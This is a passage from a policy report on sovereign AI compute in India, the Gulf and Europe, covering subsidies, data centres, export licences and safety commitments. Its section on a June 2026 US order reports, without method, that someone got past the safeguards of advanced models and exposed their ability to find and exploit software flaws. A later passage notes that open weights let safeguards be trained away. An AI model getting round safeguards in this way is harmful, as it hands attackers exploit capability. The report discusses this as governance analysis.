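The Mission also supports teams that build models. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 proposals, and the developers keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The best-known developer is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The models handle text, speech and images and are meant to cover India's 22 official languages. Joshi describes their use in education and health care, where rural patients can consult doctors and book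 appointments over WhatsApp.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is closer to a public laboratory. It has released multilingual models and demonstrated a voice assistant for farmers, but there is less public evidence of regular use than for Sarvam.

Sarvam received the largest allocation, 4,096 H100 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Over the six months of the award, that is about 18 million GPU-hours. Yet in August the government told parliament it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. That total evidently leaves out Sarvam and perhaps the other model builders, so it can't be used to judge how much of the whole pool is in use.

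The terms are also unclear. A source told Outlook Business that the state covers all the compute costs of foundation models, but Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is only 40% of its reported bill of ₹246.71 crore. The state may take 1–2% of the company in return for its support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's April 2026 valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15–30 million, against a compute bill of about $28 million. India could recover much of its money this way, but it would have far less control over Sarvam than PIF has over HUMAIN.

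This became a political problem in November 2026. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned a Bengaluru conference that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same day, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers use several models running on chips in India. Some are open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described the online backlash.

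The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said that the service runs on privately financed GPUs, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Token Factory answers half of Raghavan's complaint, because customers' data can stay in India if a Chinese model runs on an Indian server. But the intelligence is still imported, and Sarvam evidently doubts that its own models can meet all of its customers' needs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the policy more than the company, arguing that India has backed selected firms without building the industry around them.

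### An Emirati supercomputer in India

In February 2026 G42 agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chipmaker Cerebras. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The parties formalised the deal in May, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE provides the money and Cerebras the chips, and the machine will operate under Indian rules that require data to stay in the country.

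The machine would be much larger than the 1.1-exaflop system that the government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi. The two figures may not be comparable, though, because a chip's speed depends on the numerical precision of the calculation. There is no public evidence yet that the machine is running.

Joshi sees the deal as a good example of *managed interdependence*, which means choosing and limiting foreign dependencies instead of trying to end them. India gets compute without paying to build it, and G42 gets a position in a very large market. But control over the data would not give India full control over the computer, because it would still need Cerebras for replacement chips, and Washington can restrict their export.

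Joshi cites reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate such facilities for several governments. If it does so in India and then becomes an American company, the CLOUD Act could also apply to the Indian machine's records.

### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

The EU's oldest effort is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Scientists have long used these machines for work such as climate modelling. EuroHPC is now adding "AI factories" to them, which offer start-ups and researchers computing time for AI, data, training and technical help. It had selected 19 by October 2025. The fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and LUMI in Finland uses AMD's. Users apply for time, as in India, but in Europe public bodies own the computers.

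Under a separate plan, much larger sites called "AI gigafactories" would each have around 100,000 advanced chips and be mostly private. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, which it wants running by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have chosen any sites yet.

The money is uncertain as well. The headline figure is €30 billion:

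- The EU would contribute €5 billion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.
- Matching funds from member states would bring the public total above €10 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.
- Private investors would add perhaps €20 billion.

Only about €1 billion of this was committed when the call opened (Alina Maria Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). France, for example, planned to contribute €100 million. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. Seven would cost at least €28–35 billion, so the full €30 billion might not pay for all of them.

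Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as "guaranteed demand". This resembles India's plan to buy five years of GPU time. A public commitment to buy compute makes it easier for a private owner to borrow, but the public still pays if few people want the compute. The chips would still be American, so a gigafactory would give Europe more control over where its AI runs than over whether it can get the hardware.

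### Mistral and Apertus

Mistral is the nearest thing Europe has to a national champion. It is a private company, although *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes it as "public funded". The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led its largest funding round of 2025. The French state supports Mistral through the public investment bank Bpifrance, which is a shareholder, and the armed forces, which are a customer.

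Mistral also builds its own data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks, including Bpifrance, to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, about half the number in HUMAIN's October 2026 plan. The loan is a more convincing sign of commercial demand than HUMAIN's state financing, because most of the lenders were private banks risking their own money.

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a more modest project, a language model called Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Apertus is much less capable than frontier models and is poorly suited to difficult programming or mathematics.

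The canton of Ticino, where the official language is Italian, uses Apertus for confidential translation. Translation doesn't need the best model, and officials can use an open-weight model on a computer that the canton or a trusted contractor controls, without sending the text to a foreign company. The supercomputer that trained Apertus, also in Ticino, runs on Nvidia chips. But once a model is trained, no supplier can withdraw it, and a model of this size needs only a few chips to run.

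### A formula for managed interdependence

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, have tried to turn these choices into a formal model. They imagine a government that divides a fixed budget among four "pillars": data (D), compute (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), which means how well AI fits local languages and values. Each pillar gets a score from 0 to 1, and a weighted average of the scores gives a sovereignty index, S. The government also chooses a level of openness to foreign partners, O, from 0 (none) to 1. It then tries to make the following total as large as possible:

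$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,G(O) - \lambda P(O)$$

Here G(O) is the gain from openness, such as access to foreign technology, and P(O) is the exposure to foreign suppliers that comes with it. The other terms are as follows:

- **α** is the value placed on sovereignty, from 0 to 1. A government with a high α cares more about control and less about the gains from openness.
- **λ** is how much the government minds the exposure.
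- **μ** is the cost of public money. It does not appear in W, but it sets the return that spending must earn.
- **θ** is the gain from pairing data with compute. It enters through the score for models, which is M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θDC, up to a maximum of 1. In this expression x is direct spending on models and a is how effective that spending is.

Spending on each pillar has diminishing returns, so the government should keep spending on a pillar until one more rupee adds only μ/α to the sovereignty index. This threshold is the model's explanation for the difference between India and the Gulf. In India, μ is high because taxes are costly to raise and the money has many other uses, so the threshold is high and the government should ration compute. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have a low μ because of their oil wealth and a high α because of their strong preference for control, so their threshold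 is lower and much more spending is justified.

The θ term matters in both places. Singh and Sengupta did not estimate any values, but suppose for illustration that compute and models each have a weight of 0.25 and θ is 0.5. If a country's data score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, one more rupee of compute adds 27% more to the index than before. This supports the common criticism that the IndiaAI Mission spends too little on data. AIKosh, the mission's shared platform for datasets and models, gets about 2% of the budget.

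Singh and Sengupta recommend using more than 75% of the available GPUs and not expanding programmes that leave them idle. By that standard, India should put its existing chips to use before adding 10,000 more.

The model helps organise an argument but is a weak basis for decisions. Singh and Sengupta take published estimates that raising one rupee of tax costs Indian society 1.54 to 2.17 rupees, assume that α is 0.7, and get a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. But those estimates are in rupees and the sovereignty index is a score between 0 and 1, so comparing them requires first deciding how many rupees a point of sovereignty is worth.

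Several other assumptions are untested:

- Compute depends only on how much the state spends. HUMAIN and G42 have money, and their limit has often been an American licence. In the formula a country could cut itself off from every foreign supplier and keep its full compute score.
- The danger from foreign suppliers grows smoothly with openness. A real cut-off could be sudden and total.
- Extra compute always brings diminishing returns. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Akshita Singh the opposite about frontier models, where "scale compounds disproportionately". If Balaji is right, a country that spreads its chips thinly may get little for them.

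### Compared with a national champion

India's programme is much easier to check than HUMAIN, which discloses much less. Indian ministers answer questions in parliament about chips, money and users, and the agency publishes its prices and rules. Outsiders know from these disclosures that so many chips lack users. An open programme also reaches users whom a national champion would probably ignore. Of the first 190 projects that India approved, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small businesses, whereas HUMAIN's known customers are mostly foreign companies.

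Public programmes also spread risk across several projects. India is backing 20 model proposals, so if Sarvam fails, BharatGen and the others can continue. Apertus shows that a public team can make a useful model without a very large data centre.

Public programmes are worse at concentrating resources. India has more chips in its pool than HUMAIN ordered from Nvidia in October 2026, but they are spread across some 15 providers, and the largest known award to one developer is 4,096 chips. The EU needs agreement from its member states and private investors before it can build a gigafactory, while HUMAIN's two owners can settle its funding between themselves. A national champion like HUMAIN can also make long commitments to a supplier or tenant, whereas India's users complain of week-long leases.

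Speed is harder to compare, because HUMAIN's largest sites are also mostly still at the planning stage. India had thousands of subsidised chips available within a year of approving its programme, because private companies already owned them. Neither approach has yet produced a frontier model.

The public programmes have done somewhat more on safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it applies to both Mistral and American companies selling in Europe. India's Mission has a "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, but it receives only about 0.2% of the budget, roughly a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads.

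## What counts and analysts say about concentrated compute and AI governance

Governments in 67 countries now back at least one sovereign AI project, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that has published a count since April 2026. The count leaves out the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three tests for a project:

- **Government support.** The state must have signed something, such as a law, contract or formal agreement, and contributed something, such as money, land or computing time. Verbal endorsements don't count.
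- **A sovereign aim.** The project must serve national security, the economy, or the country's culture and language.
- **Substance.** The public contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges by the scale of the hardware or model.

Infrastructure must also be located in the country or region concerned. Under these rules, HUMAIN's state-owned data centres in Saudi Arabia should qualify easily, but any chips it installs in the United States should not. MGX's planned campus near Paris could count towards France's total but not the UAE's.

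The index had reached 184 projects by mid-2026, 41 of them new that year, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). India has the most, with 11, and 40% of the countries have only one project.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that about 90% of disclosed investment in sovereign AI comes from ten countries, and nearly two-thirds from the UAE and Japan alone. HUMAIN often leaves contract values out of its announcements, so disclosed totals may understate Saudi plans.

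A bigger problem is that CNAS's sums combine government roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending, because its source documents don't consistently separate them. One Emirati entry, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is almost $900,000 a chip, far more than a chip costs, so the budget presumably covers many other things. The investment ranking therefore gives a rough idea of ambition but is a poor measure of capacity.

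The index is more reliable on suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. About 63% of infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies work on about half of these projects overall. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, which could mean growing independence or just less disclosure.

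### Where the 90% figure comes from

CNAS also says that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The number comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%.

Epoch AI compiled a database of more than 500 clusters and added up their performance by country. Epoch's *GPU Clusters* puts the database's coverage at only 10–20% of the world total in March 2025, though Epoch thought the distribution broadly representative. The country shares will be wrong if companies in one country publicise their data centres more than companies in another, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

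The snapshot is also old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch's paper on the same data, found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. If that pace has continued, they have more than quadrupled since May 2025. Epoch has stopped maintaining the database and now uses other methods:

| What Epoch counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
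| AI compute, by the country where it ended up | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The second row comes from customs records and Chinese production data, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It puts the two countries' combined share at 82%, leaving 18% for everyone else instead of 10%. The methods differ, so this doesn't prove that compute has spread, but 82% is probably the better number to quote now.

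The five companies in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share has risen from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese figure. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in China. Including them would raise China's share of ownership to perhaps 7 or 8%.

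Compute can be counted by location, owner or user, and for the Gulf projects these counts give different results. Stargate UAE would add a large amount to the UAE's total if counted by location or owner, but to OpenAI's total if counted by user.

### HUMAIN's fund and American spending

Martin (2026) reports in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* that HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, describes the company as an audacious bet that Saudi Arabia can join the United States and China as an AI superpower. The sums raised so far are small for that purpose.

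HUMAIN wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund to help pay for the 250 MW of data centres it is building with Al-Moammar, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). The capacity could eventually reach 1 GW. The fund would roughly cover the buildings. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt for an AI data centre, which suggests that the 250 MW would cost close to $10 billion with chips included.

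Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in total in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. At that rate, they would spend $2.5 billion in about 30 hours.

The comparison is rough, and in some ways it overstates the American companies' advantage. Their total covers all their capital spending worldwide for one year, including Amazon's warehouses. HUMAIN's fund is a first target for a single project, and lenders might add to it. But even with the money from Aramco and Infra, HUMAIN would have about $5.8 billion, less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend in the year.

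The Emirati effort is much larger. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, cite reports that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. That is a fifth of what the American companies plan to spend in one year.

### New owners, same suppliers

One interpretation of these numbers is that state-backed Gulf companies spread ownership of compute more widely. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and every cluster that G42 or HUMAIN buys belongs to a company outside that group. The owner collects the rent, chooses the tenants within the limits of its licence, and can reserve some capacity for its own country.

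The other is that these companies extend the reach of American suppliers. CNAS argues that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud platforms only moves its exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". American policymakers see this as an advantage. The Middle East Institute (MEI) wants Washington to write its security standards for the Gulf into formal rules, so that emerging markets choose American technology over Chinese. G42 could carry American technology further. *If Compute is the New Oil*, by two Middle East specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa and that G42 leads a similar deal in Vietnam.

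The second reading fits the evidence better, but it understates what a country gains by depending on foreign chips rather than foreign cloud services. A foreign provider can withdraw a cloud service overnight, whereas chips already in a Saudi data centre will keep working if Washington refuses the next export licence. The chips will age and spare parts may run short, but the owner will have years to adjust.

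HUMAIN and G42 give up much of this benefit when they lease the chips to American developers, so they are spreading the ownership of compute faster than its use.

### Compute and oil

Analysts often compare compute with oil, partly because the same states are involved. CSIS notes that both need huge investment up front, serve civilian economies and armies, and are subject to government trade restrictions. In the Gulf, both also depend on exposed infrastructure. CSIS pointed to the 2019 drone strikes that disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production and warned that data centres could also be targeted, as they were in Iran's attacks of March 2026.

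Compute gives Gulf states less bargaining power than oil does. They own their oil, and importers have to buy from them or from a few other producers. Compute has no single point of control, CSIS explains, because it needs chips, software, energy and data centres together. The Gulf supplies energy, land and capital, which other regions also have, while the United States controls the chips. CSIS calls the result "asymmetric interdependence". The United States also needs the Gulf, because grid constraints and permitting are slowing construction at home, but it has more alternatives than the Gulf does.

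CSIS considers China a viable alternative to US suppliers for the Gulf. That seems to overstate what China could supply for data centres of a gigawatt or more. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese buyers want those chips too. The Gulf's threat to turn to China is more credible for models, because Gulf companies can already download capable Chinese ones.

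Saudi Arabia and the UAE further weaken their bargaining position by competing with each other. Oil producers gained power over prices by agreeing to restrict supply, but the two countries seek the same American chipmakers and tenants separately. If one refuses a condition, the US government can turn to the other. G42's offer to let American officials monitor its clusters makes it harder for HUMAIN to refuse a similar arrangement.

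The effect is limited because one country's concessions don't automatically bind the other. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its phone network and still got the same chip approval as the UAE in November 2025. But a joint position on how long licences should last, for example, would probably get both countries better terms than either could get alone.

### What an American licence can carry

American control of chips appeals to people worried about AI safety because almost every large data centre outside China needs American hardware, so a condition in an export licence can apply in countries with no AI safety law. Washington could add to its existing security and reporting requirements by making G42 and HUMAIN protect model weights from theft, report large training runs or admit inspectors. MEI wants the existing requirements published, which would give companies a clear standard and let outsiders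 see whether the requirements cover anything besides the diversion of chips to China.

One objection to relying on licences is that the chips may serve repression. CSIS describes two surveillance systems, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai, which combine thousands of cameras with facial recognition and behaviour analysis. Police use them for work ranging from traffic to national security, in a country that punishes political dissent severely. Both systems are older than the 2025 chip approvals, so they are evidence of what the state wants from AI, not of misuse of licensed chips. But a licence that only keeps chips away from China would not prevent them from being used for repression.

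CSIS warns that a government could use chips approved for civilian purposes to start a military programme. The distinction between civilian and military use is already unclear in the UAE, where plans for a dispersed Stargate campus include protected storage for military data.

Supplying the technology also gives Washington only limited say over its use. Abu Dhabi's public services platform, TAMM, which G42 built with Microsoft and OpenAI, handles health care, licences and payments. CSIS argues that the United States may control such technology while the host country sets the rules for it. A US licence can set conditions on the hardware, but it is poorly suited to controlling how a city government treats its residents.

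Other governments' main objection is that access depends on the politics of one country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close allies at the top and limits on chip imports for most others. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A safety condition in a licence could be withdrawn just as quickly. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds that many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence against them.

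The administration has tried to calm these fears. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told governments they could buy American systems and have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control" (quoted by consensusdrift in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*). Four months later, the US government cut foreigners off from two of the best American models.

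### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way past the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

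Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the first letter.

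Lawyers noted that the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The order had some merit for safety, since a government acted within days of learning about a dangerous flaw and the model came back with better protection. But according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch" rather than the danger itself. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

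The June order strengthened the case for sovereign AI, but more for projects like Apertus, or for running ALLaM in Saudi ministries, than for a campus leased to foreign developers. A country with a gigawatt data centre but no model of its own would have lost Fable like everyone else, while a ministry running an open-weight model on a local computer would have kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a small state could run such models for government and critical services on capacity that costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build, a tiny fraction of what Stargate UAE will cost.

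An open-weight fallback has weaknesses too. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20. That gap matters for cyber defence, but much less for translating documents or answering letters.

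Washington could also restrict the fallback. In the same month, it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough machines to run them.

CNAS argues that no country will accept complete dependence on American AI, so Washington should make access more predictable and help its partners build their own capability. Doing so would also help anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to licences, because governments are more likely to accept conditions from a supplier they expect to keep.

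### The companies' safety commitments

The known licence conditions don't cover model safety, so commitments on it are mostly voluntary. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework, set the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below it. G42 published its framework in February 2025. No regulator enforces these commitments, and G42 decides for itself whether it has complied.

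HUMAIN did not exist when companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and it does not appear to have made an equivalent public commitment since. Some of its partners did sign, including xAI, the largest user it has announced. OpenAI, the main user of Stargate UAE, also signed. A developer's commitments still apply when its models run in a Gulf data centre, so some sort of safety promise from HUMAIN's customers would cover much of the capacity it plans to lease.

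The gap is wider for models that HUMAIN itself offers, such as the 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model it has promised. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so it matters who tests the model before release and what they would do if it failed. HUMAIN has no known framework covering either point. The EU's AI Act could apply to models HUMAIN offered in Europe, but not to its Saudi business.

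Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a Saudi or Emirati signature would place few firm obligations on HUMAIN or G42.
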